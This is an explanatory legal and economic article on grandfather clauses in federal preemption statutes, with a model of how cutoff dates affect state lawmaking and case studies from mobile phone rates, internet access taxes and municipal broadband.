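# Grandfather Clauses in Federal Preemption and the Race to Regulate New Technology

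## What is a grandfather clause in a preemption law?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. States can also preempt the laws of their own cities and counties. When Congress preempts state law, it must decide what happens to the laws states have already passed. One common answer is a grandfather clause, which exempts state laws that exist by a stated cutoff date but not later ones. Congress has written such clauses for credit reporting, mobile phone rates and toxic chemicals. It now faces the same question for artificial intelligence. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws.

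The term "grandfather clause" comes from voting laws that Southern states adopted between 1890 and 1908. These laws imposed literacy tests and other hurdles but exempted men who could vote before the Civil War, or by some other early date, and their descendants, so that the burden fell on Black citizens. In *Guinn v. United States* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's version, which used a cutoff date of January 1, 1866, because the justices could find no reason for that date except to restore the conditions that the Fifteenth Amendment had ended.

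### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Congress can preempt state law because the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides the Supreme Court's preemption cases into two groups. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute which state laws it displaces. It is implied when courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. Courts infer this where federal regulation leaves no room for state rules in a whole field, such as nuclear safety or locomotive equipment. They also infer it where a state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's goals.

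An express preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a federal minimum that states may exceed. For example, the federal law on electronic fund transfers preserves any state law that gives consumers greater protection. A ceiling bars states from adding stricter or different requirements. The usual wording, which Congress used for slaughterhouses, forbids state rules "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that this wording displaced California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both the state and federal rules. State rules that match the federal ones can survive a ceiling, and the Court has read two statutes with this wording to allow them.

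Grandfather clauses matter mostly when a federal law sets a ceiling, which voids stricter state laws unless Congress makes an exception. Exempting state laws that predate a cutoff is one of the simplest exceptions to write. A state law's age rarely matters under a federal floor, which allows stricter state laws whether they are old or new.

A grandfather clause is a type of savings clause, a provision that shields some category of state law from preemption. How much a savings clause protects depends heavily on its exact words. The Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the final test, and it looks for that purpose first in the text. It has sometimes also presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, but Adkins and colleagues describe its use of that presumption as inconsistent. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have disagreed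 about whether the presumption applies to express preemption clauses. A savings clause also does not always prevent implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), the Court relied partly on a savings clause to hold that the federal vehicle safety act did not expressly preempt a lawsuit against a carmaker, but it held that federal law impliedly preempted the suit.

### How Congress can treat laws already on the books

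Congress can preempt both existing and future state laws. Federal pesticide law, for example, provides that states shall not "impose or continue in effect" labeling requirements beyond the federal ones, which bars new requirements and ends old ones.

A grandfather clause can exempt from preemption what states had enacted by a certain date. When Congress rewrote the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, it let states keep enforcing any action taken, requirement imposed, or "requirement enacted" on a specific chemical before April 22 of that year, according to the U.S. Code.

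A grandfather clause can instead save only state laws that were in effect by a certain date, which is a harder test to meet. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs the companies that compile credit files, sets national rules on how fast those companies must handle disputes and what their reports may contain. On both subjects, the U.S. Code (2011) exempts "any State law in effect on September 30, 1996." An even stricter version would save only laws that a state was already enforcing.

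Congress can also exempt a state law only as it read on a particular date. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) preempts most state laws on employee benefit plans. In January 1983, after lobbying by Hawaii's congressional delegation, Congress exempted the state's Prepaid Health Care Act. The exemption does not cover amendments made after September 2, 1974, to the extent that they go beyond what the U.S. Code calls "the effective administration" of the act. The court in *Council of Hawaii Hotels v. Agsalud* (1984) accordingly described the exemption as covering the act as it existed on that date. A state law in this position is a frozen law, meaning that the state may keep it but the exemption does not cover substantive changes.

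A named-law exemption saves particular state laws by title or section number. A state law that isn't listed is not exempt, however old it is. The Hawaii provision is one such exemption, and the credit reporting act has many more, including provisions of seven states on how often a company must give people disclosures from their files. Each entry ends with a parenthesis such as "(as in effect on December 4, 2003)", so the exemption covers only the version of the law in effect on that date.

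A grandfather clause can also let a state ask to keep its rules. In 1993 Congress took away the states' power to set mobile phone rates. Under the U.S. Code's *Mobile services* section, a state that was already regulating rates on June 1, 1993 had one year from the act's passage to file a petition asking the Federal Communications Commission for permission to continue. The state's rules stayed in force until the Commission finished with the petition, which it had to do within twelve months. To get permission, the state had to show that market conditions did not protect subscribers from unreasonable rates, or that this was so and mobile service was also replacing landlines for a substantial part of the state. A state without existing rate regulation could also petition, but it could not regulate rates while it waited.

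Finally, Congress can attach a sunset, a date or event on which either the exemption or the preemption itself expires. Under the chemicals law, a state can obtain a waiver that lets it restrict a chemical while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies the risks, and one kind of waiver lasts "until such time as the Administrator publishes the risk evaluation." Preemption under the credit reporting act was once set to end for any more protective state law "enacted after January 1, 2004", provided the state declared that it meant to supplement the federal act. Congress repealed that provision in December 2003, a few weeks before states could use it. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a House draft of June 2026 would stop states for three years from crafting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

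Real statutes mix these methods, and two drafting details can matter as much as the choice among them. One is what the date applies to. The chemicals law has a second grandfather clause, for any action taken under a state law "that was in effect on August 31, 2003." EPA's *Frequent Questions on the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* reads this clause as setting a deadline for the state law but not for the action. On that reading, a state could issue a new regulation decades later under a broad chemicals statute from 2002, and the regulation would still be exempt. EPA calls its reading general and preliminary, but the Senate debate over the bill supports it.

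Grandfather clauses also differ in how much of the federal act's preemption they lift. Under the chemicals law, "[n]othing in this chapter" preempts a grandfathered requirement, so no part of the act can displace it. The credit reporting act's exemption for laws in effect in 1996 is narrower. It lifts one particular bar, but a separate, general rule still displaces state laws that are inconsistent with the act. The Supreme Court has twice read savings clauses that mention only a "State" to protect city and county ordinances as well.

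### One cutoff date, three states

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording can change the result. Suppose Congress regulates sidewalk delivery robots, bars states from making their own rules, and sets a June 1 cutoff date. Three states have acted.

Alder enacted a robot speed limit last year, and it took effect in January. Alder's transport department has not yet inspected a robot or fined anyone. Birch's governor signed a similar law in April, but it takes effect only next January, to give companies time to prepare. Cedar's legislature passed a bill in May. The bill is still on the governor's desk on June 1 and is signed on June 10.

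| What Congress writes | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Saves laws enacted by June 1 | Survives | Survives | Falls |
| Saves laws in effect on June 1 | Survives | Falls | Falls |
| Saves laws enforced by June 1 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Saves laws in effect on June 1, as they read that day | Survives, without later changes | Falls | Falls |
| Saves Birch's law by name | Falls | Survives | Falls |
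| Lets a state with a law in effect on June 1 petition to keep it | Survives while the agency decides | Falls | Falls |
| Saves laws enacted by June 1, until the end of 2030 | Survives until then | Survives until then | Falls |

The answers in the table differ because "enacted", "in effect" and "enforced" refer to different stages of a law. A bill becomes an enacted law when the governor signs it, or when it becomes law without a signature or over a veto. It takes effect on the date the legislature sets, which may be much later. Enforcement starts later still, once an agency has written any rules it needs and begun to apply them. Congress, for example, delayed the 1996 credit reporting amendments by 365 days, and it put off the ban on state regulation of mobile phone rates for a year after the 1993 act. If a state gives the same notice, its law is enacted but not in effect during that year,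 as in Birch.

"Enforced" is also the vaguest of the three. Alder's lawyers could argue that its law was already being enforced because companies had slowed their robots to comply, even if none had paid a fine. Unless Congress defines the word, a court has to decide whether that counts as enforcement.

Cedar loses under every wording in the table, even though its legislature had finished its part of the work. Congress could write a rule that covers earlier stages of lawmaking. The chemicals law does this for one of its waivers, which EPA must grant to a state that has, by a certain point, enacted a statute or "proposed or finalized an administrative action." A state can therefore qualify for that waiver with a proposed regulation, but not with a pending bill.

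### Backdated cutoffs and open windows

Whether Cedar had any chance to qualify depends on when it could have learned of the cutoff date. Suppose the president signs the robot act on September 1. A June 1 cutoff would be a backdated cutoff, one earlier than the day the preempting law passes, and states could no longer act to meet it once they saw the finished act. A December 1 cutoff would instead create an open window, a period after the date becomes known in which a state can still pass a law that will be exempt. If the act says "enacted", Cedar's law of June 10 would be exempt, as would Birch's, and a fourth state with no robot law would have three months to pass one. If the act says "in effect", Birch would have until December 1 to move up its January start date.

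Congress has backdated cutoffs by very different lengths of time. The chemicals law's cutoff was April 22, 2016, two months before the president signed it on June 22. The mobile phone law's cutoff was June 1, 1993, ten weeks before the act of August 10. Hawaii's exemption reached back more than eight years. The credit reporting amendments of 1996 instead set the cutoff on the day of enactment.

A window can open before Congress has passed anything, because the date in a pending bill is public. The Congressional Research Service (2015) described two chemicals bills on June 25, 2015, two days after the House passed its version by 398 votes to 1. Both would have preserved state requirements in effect as of August 1, 2015, then more than five weeks away. States still had time to meet that date, but no assurance that it would stay in the bill. The 2016 act used April 22, 2016 instead, which gave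 states more than eight additional months. If Congress had kept the August date and still passed the act in June 2016, what began as an open window would have become a backdated cutoff by the time the bill was law.

The cutoff can also be a future event. When EPA publishes the scope of its study of a high-priority chemical, the chemicals law bars states from adding restrictions on that chemical until the study ends or its deadline passes. A state may keep enforcing a statute it enacted before the scope came out. A state that acts within 18 months of the start of EPA's process for choosing priorities, and before the scope comes out, can also claim a waiver that EPA must grant. This window opens again for each chemical EPA takes up, but acting within it protects a state only during the study. If EPA then restricts the chemical or finds that it poses no unreasonable risk, the law's permanent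 preemption applies to old and new state restrictions on the uses and risks EPA studied, unless another exemption applies.

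## Why would a cutoff date make a legislature act early, or not at all?

A future cutoff date gives a state legislature a reason to pass a bill it would otherwise have spent another year on, even if the bill is worse as a result. If Congress intends to exempt no state laws, the legislature has a reason to drop the bill.

### A simple model

A small model shows when each reason prevails. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a state legislature wants to regulate a new technology. It can pass a careful law next year, after the cutoff date, or a hasty one this year, before it. Four quantities matter:

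- V is the value to the state of the careful law.
- q is the share of V that the hasty law delivers.
- c is the cost of haste, such as the other bills that legislators set aside and the favors they trade to move quickly.
- p is the chance that Congress enacts a ceiling that exempts laws passed by a date still ahead.

Suppose also that the state can repair a hasty law if Congress does nothing. The state then ends up with the full V whether or not it hurried, so hurrying only loses it c. If Congress does act, a state that hurried keeps a law worth q × V, while a state that waited has no law. The expected gain from hurrying is therefore p × q × V, and hurrying is worthwhile when that gain exceeds c.

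Suppose V is 100. If the hasty law is 60 percent as good as the careful one (q = 0.6) and the chance that Congress acts is one in five (p = 0.2), the expected gain from acting early is 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12. Haste is worthwhile if its downside is less than 12. But legislators can rarely be sure that a date in a pending bill will hold, as the shifting cutoffs in the chemicals bills of 2015 and 2016 showed. If they see only an even chance of acting before the final cutoff, the expected gain falls to 6, and haste is worthwhile only if its downside is less than that.

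Other terms move the threshold too:

| What the legislature expects | Haste pays if c is below |
|---|---|
| The date is certainly ahead | 12 |
| An even chance that the date is still ahead | 6 |
| The date is ahead, and states may improve exempt laws later | 20 |
| The date is ahead, but the ceiling lapses after three years | 3.6 |
| The cutoff has already passed | Never |
| Congress exempts nothing | Never |
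| The date is ahead, but the state could never repair a hasty law | Never |

The threshold rises to 20 when states may amend exempt laws, because a hurried law would eventually reach the full 100 instead of staying at 60. Legislators can get a similar benefit if the date applies to statutes but not to the regulations under them, which is how EPA reads one clause of the chemicals law. They could then pass a short, broad statute before the cutoff and leave the details to an agency.

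A state loses less by waiting if the ceiling lapses, as the three-year one in the House draft of June 2026 would. If three years of the careful law are worth 30 to the state, it gains only 0.2 × 0.6 × 30 = 3.6 by rushing.

The last row depends on politics inside the state, because companies that like the loopholes in a hasty law may block its repair for good. In that case, the state chooses between a law worth 60 for certain and an 80 percent chance of one worth 100, so it should wait even if rushing itself has no downside. Acting early could be better only if p were above 0.4.

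States will also differ in q and c. A committee that has worked on a bill for two years might finish early with little loss, while a state starting from nothing would spend a lot of effort on a poor law. A cutoff date should therefore mostly speed up bills that are already well advanced.

The threat of preemption can also stop a state from legislating. Let K be the cost of passing any law, and suppose Congress will exempt nothing, so that p is now the chance that Congress will impose a ceiling ending every state law on the subject. The state acts only if (1 − p) × V exceeds K. If V is 100 and K is 85, a state that faces no threat gains 15 by legislating. A one-in-five chance of preemption cuts the law's expected value to 80, which is less than K, so the state does nothing. If Congress instead offers a window long enough to finish a careful law, the law is worth 100 whether or not Congress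 acts, and the state goes ahead. For a state that has no law yet, a backdated cutoff has the same effect as no exemption.

The deterrent is weaker than this calculation suggests when Congress is slow. A law that operates for five years before Congress displaces it still gives the state five years of benefits.

### The effect of expecting an exemption

Lawyers and economists who study "legal transitions" ask more broadly how government should treat people who invested under old rules when those rules change. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow of Harvard Law School argued that uncertainty about government action is in many respects like any other uncertainty, and that markets usually handle it more efficiently than government relief does.

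Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, compares relief from legal reform to government compensation for flood damage. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains because they ignore the part of the loss that the government will cover. Similarly, a manufacturer that expects relief from a future ban on a harmful product will invest too much in making it. The expectation of relief distorts this decision even if the relief has no effect on which reforms the government adopts.

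In state lawmaking, the state law corresponds to the investment, the federal ceiling to the ban, and the grandfather clause to the relief. Kaplow discusses a case similar to a cutoff date set in the future, in which a reform takes effect only after a delay. New investment "may accelerate to qualify" for the old rules, especially if the government will permanently exempt whatever people build before the effective date. He notes that grandfathering can even leave an old investor better off than before, because a ban on new producers protects existing ones from competition.

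Kaplow's reasoning also suggests that backdating a cutoff cannot fully remove the incentive to legislate early. A backdated cutoff gives states no reason to hurry once it is announced. But if states come to expect that Congress will exempt older laws, and cannot tell where the date will fall, each has some reason to legislate before any bill exists. The model represents this uncertainty as an even chance of exemption, and the odds improve the sooner a state acts.

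The analogy is imperfect, partly because Kaplow assumes for most of his argument that the government's reform is a good one, and he says that discouraging investment in a beneficial product would be counterproductive. If a federal ceiling would be a mistake, it is a loss when the threat of preemption keeps a state from passing a law, and a hasty law that survives may be a gain. The case for exemptions as insurance also looks weaker for states than for individuals, since Kaplow compares lower levels of government to large firms whose many owners spread the risk.

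*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* makes an economic argument that grandfathering is sometimes desirable, because adjusting to a new rule is costly and the new rule's benefits count only to the extent that they exceed those of complying with the old one. This argument is strongest for state laws that companies have obeyed for years. It offers little support for a law that a state passes in the last week before the cutoff, since nobody has yet adjusted to it.

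Other scholars reject the comparison with floods. *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance* criticizes this literature for treating changes in law as if they were changes in fact. The criticism has force here because a state, unlike a homeowner facing a flood, can try to influence the outcome by lobbying Congress, and its own laws may change what Congress does.

### State laws that provoke federal ones

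The model treats p as fixed, but several scholars argue that state laws raise it. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian made this argument about air pollution in 1985. As DeShazo and Freeman recount it, the car and soft coal industries faced inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws, so they asked Congress for uniform standards that would preempt those laws. The first significant federal air pollution laws resulted partly from this lobbying.

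DeShazo and Freeman, in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), call this "defensive preemption theory" and identify a second source of pressure on Congress, from environmentalists and state and local governments. These groups want a federal standard because it can solve a problem that no state can solve alone, spread the cost of regulation and help industries in their own states. When both sides want a federal law at the same time, even for different reasons, Congress is likely to act sooner.

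Their main example was climate change. States had adopted renewable energy requirements, limits on power plants and tailpipe rules while Congress did little. DeShazo and Freeman expected federal climate legislation soon, including cap-and-trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Pressure from the states came with serious federal attention, and the House passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never did.

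Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that state laws can get Congress to take up divisive issues it tends to avoid, because the businesses that states regulate then ask Congress for relief. Business groups have a more consistent incentive to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it, so an issue is more likely to reach Congress when business has to raise it. Hills concludes that courts should be slow to infer preemption, because businesses have less need to make their case publicly in Congress if courts displace state laws on their own.

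*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* gives industry a smaller role and attributes federal environmental law to older, heavily developed states that were already moving toward regulation. Minimum air standards gave those states an advantage over less developed and less polluted ones, and federal water programs brought them subsidies. The paper argues that federal climate legislation failed because most states would have lost from it in the short and medium term. On this view, p depends mainly on how many states stand to gain from a federal rule. Industry pressure and state advantage could both have contributed to the air pollution laws, and one wave of statutes is too little evidence to separate their effects.

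If state laws do raise p, laws passed while the window is open can prompt other states to act early too. Suppose a first group of states hurries to meet the date, industry responds by pressing Congress harder, and p rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The threshold for every other state then rises from 12 to 18, so more of them hurry. The first group has little reason to weigh this effect, because a likelier ceiling mainly harms states that have not acted. Industry should prefer a backdated cutoff or no exemption, since each exempt law makes the national rule less uniform.

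### Calendars, credit and bargaining

Legislators also have reasons to hurry or wait that the model leaves out, such as the legislative calendar. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so they can't use a window that opens and closes within an even-numbered year unless they hold a special session. In other states, the end of the session forces decisions every year, so a burst of laws before a federal cutoff date may only reflect the usual deadline.

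Legislators can also claim credit for a law on the day it passes, whether or not it survives. A threatened ceiling therefore deters them less, because they do not bear the whole loss if Congress later voids the law. Early credit also gives them a reason to rush a bill that does little for the state.

A state law can also be valuable as a message to Congress. LeClercq (2025) describes bills that states use to signal resistance to federal preemption, recruit other states and present a united position to Congress. States have tried this with daylight-saving time, which federal law governs. LeClercq considers that campaign politically promising but does not think the strategy solves every problem that preemption causes. A state may also hope that Congress will copy its law into the federal standard, which would preserve much of the law's value even under a federal ceiling.

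In the model, a benefit of this kind adds to the value of a law that Congress later displaces. The state in the earlier example gave up when K was 85 and the expected value of its law was 80. If passing the law also brings 10 in bargaining power, the total is 90 and the state legislates. A state can therefore pass a law that it expects Congress to override.

### How to tell a rush from ordinary growth

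A rising count of state laws before a cutoff date is weak evidence of a rush, because states pass laws for many reasons. Suppose states pass 10 laws on a subject in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the year that ends with the cutoff. The count doubled in the final year, but it had also doubled the year before, so the cutoff may not explain the increase. If states had instead passed 60 laws in the final year, the 20 beyond another doubling would need an explanation.

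Researchers have measured a rush of this kind in land development. Owners who fear that the government will restrict building to protect nature may build first, the "race to develop" in the title of Dana's *Natural preservation and the race to develop*. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, estimated that development sped up by roughly one year overall, and found that parcels of habitat lost value when the government published its habitat map. The loss in value makes the estimate more convincing because it indicates that buyers and sellers expected the restrictions to cost them money.

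A study of state laws would need similar comparisons. It would need to compare states whose legislatures could meet before the cutoff with states whose legislatures could not. It would also need to compare the threatened subject with others that the same legislatures handled in the same session. If laws on self-driving cars and laws on drones both double in a year when Congress threatens to preempt only the first, the cutoff date probably did not cause the increase.

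The details of state laws can reveal more than their number about whether states are rushing to meet a cutoff. If a federal bill saves only laws "in effect" by a certain date, states in a rush should move up their start dates, which they would have no such reason to do if the bill said "enacted". Researchers could also check whether states sped up when a bill whose cutoff had not yet passed advanced in Congress, and slowed down when it stalled. Unusually short periods between introduction and signing would also suggest a rush, as would broad statutes that leave most decisions to an agency. Sponsors' statements are weaker evidence, because a legislator who boasts of acting before Congress may have planned to pass the bill that year anyway.

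The number of state laws passed after the date helps explain the earlier rise only if the federal bill fails. If Congress enacts the ceiling, new state laws will dwindle whatever caused the rise, because the ceiling bars them. If the bill fails, a dip below the earlier trend would suggest that states had passed laws earlier than they otherwise would have. If there is no dip, either the date had little effect or it led states to pass laws they would never otherwise have passed, and the comparison between states would have to settle which.

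Deterrence is harder to detect, because it leaves no law to count. The best evidence would be bills that stall when preemption looks likely and return when it looks less likely. Most state bills fail for reasons unrelated to preemption, so a researcher would have to show that these bills failed more often than similar ones on subjects Congress had left alone.

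## What did cutoff dates do in telephone and internet regulation?

A cutoff date is easiest to judge once most of its effects are known. Communications law has three finished or nearly finished cases: state control of mobile phone rates, state taxes on internet access, and city-owned broadband networks.

### Mobile phone rates

In the 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed two cellular companies in each local market, and states differed on whether to regulate the companies' prices. *Is Federal Preemption Efficient in Cellular Phone Regulation* (Hazlett, 2003) lists 22 states and Puerto Rico as regulating rates in January 1993, nine of them fully and 14 in part. The other 28 states and the District of Columbia did not regulate them.

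The 1993 act ended this power but let states that already regulated rates petition the FCC to continue. Because the cutoff date came before the act passed, no state could adopt rules just to qualify.

Eight states that already regulated rates filed petitions in 1994. RCR Wireless' *Carriers Oppose State Oversight of California's Cellular Industry* names them as Arizona, California, Connecticut, Hawaii, Louisiana, New York, Ohio and Wyoming. Wyoming withdrew when its legislature passed a deregulation bill, according to Gregson's *FCC Rules Local Public Utilities Can't Regulate Wireless Charges* (1995). The other 15 jurisdictions on Hazlett's list gave up their rules without petitioning. Some may have cared little about them, and others may have thought a petition hopeless.

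In 1994 the FCC put the burden of proof on the states and warned that they would have to "clear substantial hurdles". It also listed eight kinds of evidence it wanted to see, which the Second Circuit set out in *Connecticut Department of Public Utility Control v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996). They included each carrier's customers, revenues and rates of return, price trends, barriers to new competitors, specific allegations of anticompetitive conduct backed by sworn statements, and customer complaints.

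The states asked for little time. California wanted about 18 months to complete a study of rates and services. Connecticut wanted to regulate wholesale rates until July 1996, with a possible extension to October 1997. But their evidence tended to weaken their case. California argued that its rates were among the highest in the country and had not fallen along with the carriers' costs. This supported protecting customers, but it also suggested that state oversight had not worked. California had let carriers charge retail customers as much as they would pay. New York conceded that it regulated lightly and argued that the threat of stricter rules kept prices down.

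In May 1995 the FCC denied all seven remaining petitions. Connecticut's case shows how hard the test was to meet. State regulators had found that the market was highly concentrated and would face no real competition for several years, and that carriers' own retail affiliates sold service for less than independent resellers paid for it wholesale. The FCC replied that a lack of full competition was not enough. When Congress banned state rate regulation, it knew each market had only two cellular carriers, so accepting that argument would have let the exception cancel the rule. The FCC also pointed to falling rates in Connecticut and the approach of new digital competitors. Above all, the state's regulators had called their own findings on profits and pricing inconclusive.

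Two other states asked the FCC to reconsider and lost, while Connecticut appealed directly to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for its region. Connecticut objected that the FCC had faulted it for offering no evidence on how carriers reinvested their profits, which was not on the list of eight kinds of evidence, and that the FCC had relied on future competition when the statute asked about present conditions. The court, which owed the agency considerable deference, rejected both points because the list was only a guide and carriers were already cutting prices in expectation of new rivals. The central question was whether the rates were unreasonable, and Connecticut conceded at oral argument that it had never found that they were.

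The exemption therefore let the seven states keep regulating for only about nine more months while the FCC considered their petitions, or up to a year where a state sought reconsideration.

Hazlett treats the episode as a natural experiment. If state rules had been holding prices down, prices should have jumped when the rules ended. The national average price per minute rose from 51 to 57 cents between 1991 and 1993, but it was back at 51 cents in 1995 and down to about 12 cents by 2002. Hazlett concludes that state regulation did not generally lower rates.

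The figures rule out a large national price jump, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the states' rules than Hazlett suggests. They average regulated and unregulated states together. California and New York, two of the largest markets, kept their rules until May 1995, so a comparison of 1993 with 1995 covers only a few months after those rules ended. Hazlett acknowledges that the expected arrival of new competitors could also explain the fall in prices. The article discloses that Hazlett was a senior adviser to a consulting firm that had worked for Verizon Wireless.

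After Congress limited state regulation of one subject, states turned to related ones, using the power Congress had preserved for them over the "other terms and conditions" of mobile service. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Denying Application for Rehearing* (1998) rejected carriers' challenges to a decision that California still had some authority over them. By 2003 several states were considering rules on contract length, advertising and trial periods.

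### Taxes on internet access

In the late 1990s, some states began to charge sales tax on monthly internet access fees. The federal *Internet Tax Freedom Act*, which became law on October 21, 1998, put a three-year moratorium on taxes on internet access and on taxes that singled out electronic commerce. It exempted any access tax that a state or locality had "generally imposed and actually enforced" before October 1, 1998.

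The House first tried exempting states by name instead. *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (Noto, 1998) describes the bill it passed in June 1998, which exempted eight states. Each would have had to pass a law within a year affirming that it meant to tax internet access. The condition mattered because officials had applied existing sales taxes to the new service without a legislative vote. The governors of South Carolina and Texas had voluntarily taken their states off the list. Eleven days before the act became law, the House Judiciary Committee's *Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998* (1998) still contained a similar list, with the section number of each state's tax law.

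The final act replaced the list of named states with a cutoff date and dropped the required vote. This let Texas benefit even though its governor had given up its place on the list, and the state later collected more under the exemption than any other.

Congress also chose the strictest of the usual tests, actual enforcement. Under the version of the act passed in 2004, a statute had to authorize the tax before October 1, 1998. Either providers must also have had a reasonable opportunity to know that the tax applied to them, for example through a rule or public proclamation from the tax agency, or the state must have generally been collecting it. *Internet Access Tax Moratorium* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, records that some providers still disputed whether the taxes in North Dakota, Wisconsin and certain Colorado cities qualified.

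Nothing suggests that states rushed to beat the cutoff date. The named-state bill gave unlisted states no reason to try, and the October cutoff had already passed when the act became law. Fewer than a fifth of households had an internet connection in 1998, and GAO concluded that the moratorium came so early that states had little opportunity to tax internet access before it became widespread. Montana had a telecommunications tax that covered two-way data service, but the moratorium stopped the state from applying it to internet access, according to *Internet Tax Legislation* (Noto, 2000). Not every state wanted the revenue, and California passed its own moratorium in August 1998, before Congress acted.

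Thirteen states and the District of Columbia were taxing internet access in early 1998. Over the next two decades, more than half of those states stopped, and the money at stake for the rest grew greatly.

| Period | States still taxing access under the exemption | Estimated yearly revenue at stake |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 10 | $75 million |
| 2007, as forecast in 2003 | Up to 10 | $80 million to $120 million |
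| 2014 | 7 | $563 million |
| Fiscal 2021, as forecast in 2020 | 6 | Nearly $1 billion |

The first estimate comes from the Federation of Tax Administrators, which Noto cites, and the second from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which GAO cites. The third appears in the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) and the last in Bloomberg Tax's *$1 Billion in Taxes on Internet Access Set to Vanish in July* (2020). The estimates use different methods, so the trend is more reliable than any single figure. State officials gave GAO rough approximations, and CBO's staff were skeptical of some of the numbers states sent.

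The states that kept their taxes collected little from them in the early years. Texas collected about $50 million in 2004, roughly one-sixth of 1 percent of its tax revenue. The revenue became substantial as subscriptions, including mobile data plans, grew. By 2020 Texas accounted for about half of the six states' total.

Several states repealed their taxes voluntarily. Connecticut scheduled its repeal for July 2001, and in 2015 North Dakota voted to end its tax in mid-2017. A state that repealed its tax could not easily bring it back, because in 2007 Congress revoked the exemption of any state that had dropped its tax since 1998. No state could join or rejoin the exempt group, so it shrank over time.

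#### Eight extensions and a lapse

The moratorium was meant to last three years while a commission studied the taxation of electronic commerce. Congress extended it eight times, once for only 11 days, before making it permanent in February 2016. Congress also repeatedly debated the exemption. In May 2000 the House voted 352 to 75 to extend the moratorium for five years and remove the exemption, but the extension enacted in 2001 kept the exemption.

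As with mobile phones, states focused on what federal law did not cover. The 1998 act's ban did not apply to telecommunications services, so some states classified part of DSL, a broadband service over telephone lines, as telecommunications and taxed it without needing an exemption. Michael Mazerov of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, and David Quam of the National Governors Association counted at least 27 states and localities doing this, Fox News reported.

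In late 2004 Congress extended its ban on taxing internet access to DSL and added a second grandfather clause. The clause let governments keep taxes they were already enforcing on November 1, 2003, but only until November 1, 2005. States had less than a year after the new law to replace the revenue. According to Tax Notes, Congress also gave one Wisconsin telecommunications tax its own end date and explicitly protected a fee that Texas cities charged telephone companies.

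The 2004 law also ended a lapse in the moratorium, which had expired on November 1, 2003. For 13 months no federal law barred new taxes on internet access, but states had little to gain by starting one. Nellen (2004), in *Internet Tax Moratorium Update*, noted that several bills to extend, expand or tighten the moratorium were pending, so states could expect it to return. Congress renewed the ban retroactively, and neither cutoff date protected a tax that began during the lapse.

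#### The end of the exemption

The 2016 law made the ban permanent but ended the exemption on June 30, 2020. The seven states that still taxed access had more than four years to prepare, but all except North Dakota, whose repeal was already under way, kept their taxes until the deadline. Hawaii, New Mexico, Ohio, South Dakota, Texas and Wisconsin had to stop taxing access on July 1, 2020, as EY (2020) explained, and so did some Colorado cities, according to Deloitte (2020). They lost this revenue in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when all states faced budget shortfalls.

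Whether ending the exemption broke a promise depends on what Congress had promised. *Congress Should End*, a 2014 paper by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities opposing an earlier bill, called a permanent ban "a breach of faith with state and local governments." It argued that Congress had meant the moratorium to be temporary and had not offered the exemption merely as time to phase out old taxes. But every version of the exemption had an end date, and states had known since at least 2000 that a large majority of the House wanted to remove it.

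The think tank cites a GAO study that found no evidence that the exempt taxes significantly affected whether households subscribed to broadband or companies offered it. The think tank also estimated that states and localities without an exemption gave up almost $6.5 billion a year by 2012. The Congressional Research Service considers this an upper limit because the estimate assumes that every state would have taxed internet access if it could, although several exempt states had chosen to stop.

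### City broadband networks

Two states have set cutoff dates for their own cities in different ways. Both laws followed lobbying by telephone or cable companies that did not want cities to compete with them by selling internet service.

Pennsylvania's Act 183, signed on November 30, 2004, barred cities from selling broadband in areas where the local telephone company had promised the state to modernize its network. The law exempted services that cities had running by January 1, 2006, which gave them 13 months to start one. After that, a city had to ask the telephone company for the speeds it wanted, and it could build its own network only if the company turned it down or failed to deliver.

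There is little sign that Pennsylvania's cities hurried to build networks before the cutoff. Kutztown, a small borough, already had a fiber network and kept it. Philadelphia was planning citywide wireless service, so it had the most to gain from acting before the cutoff. But it did not have to, because Verizon, the local telephone company, agreed while the bill was pending not to block the project. In late 2005 Philadelphia chose the internet provider EarthLink to build the network, and most of the construction came after the cutoff. EarthLink abandoned the project in 2008 for lack of customers.

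A city that wants a network needs engineers, a construction contract and usually a bond issue, and it cannot arrange any of these as quickly as a legislature can pass a bill. In the earlier model's terms, the cost of haste was very high. The law also required a working service, so a city could not qualify by passing a short ordinance and working out the details later.

North Carolina's municipal broadband law took effect in May 2011 but exempted only cities that were already providing service on January 1 of that year, so cities could not qualify by starting service just before it took effect. Other cities had to hold a referendum before borrowing for a network and could not price their service below cost, with cost including the taxes a private company would pay. Exempt cities were free of these rules only within areas the law defined. Wilson, for example, could sell its Greenlight fiber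 service throughout Wilson County but not beyond it.
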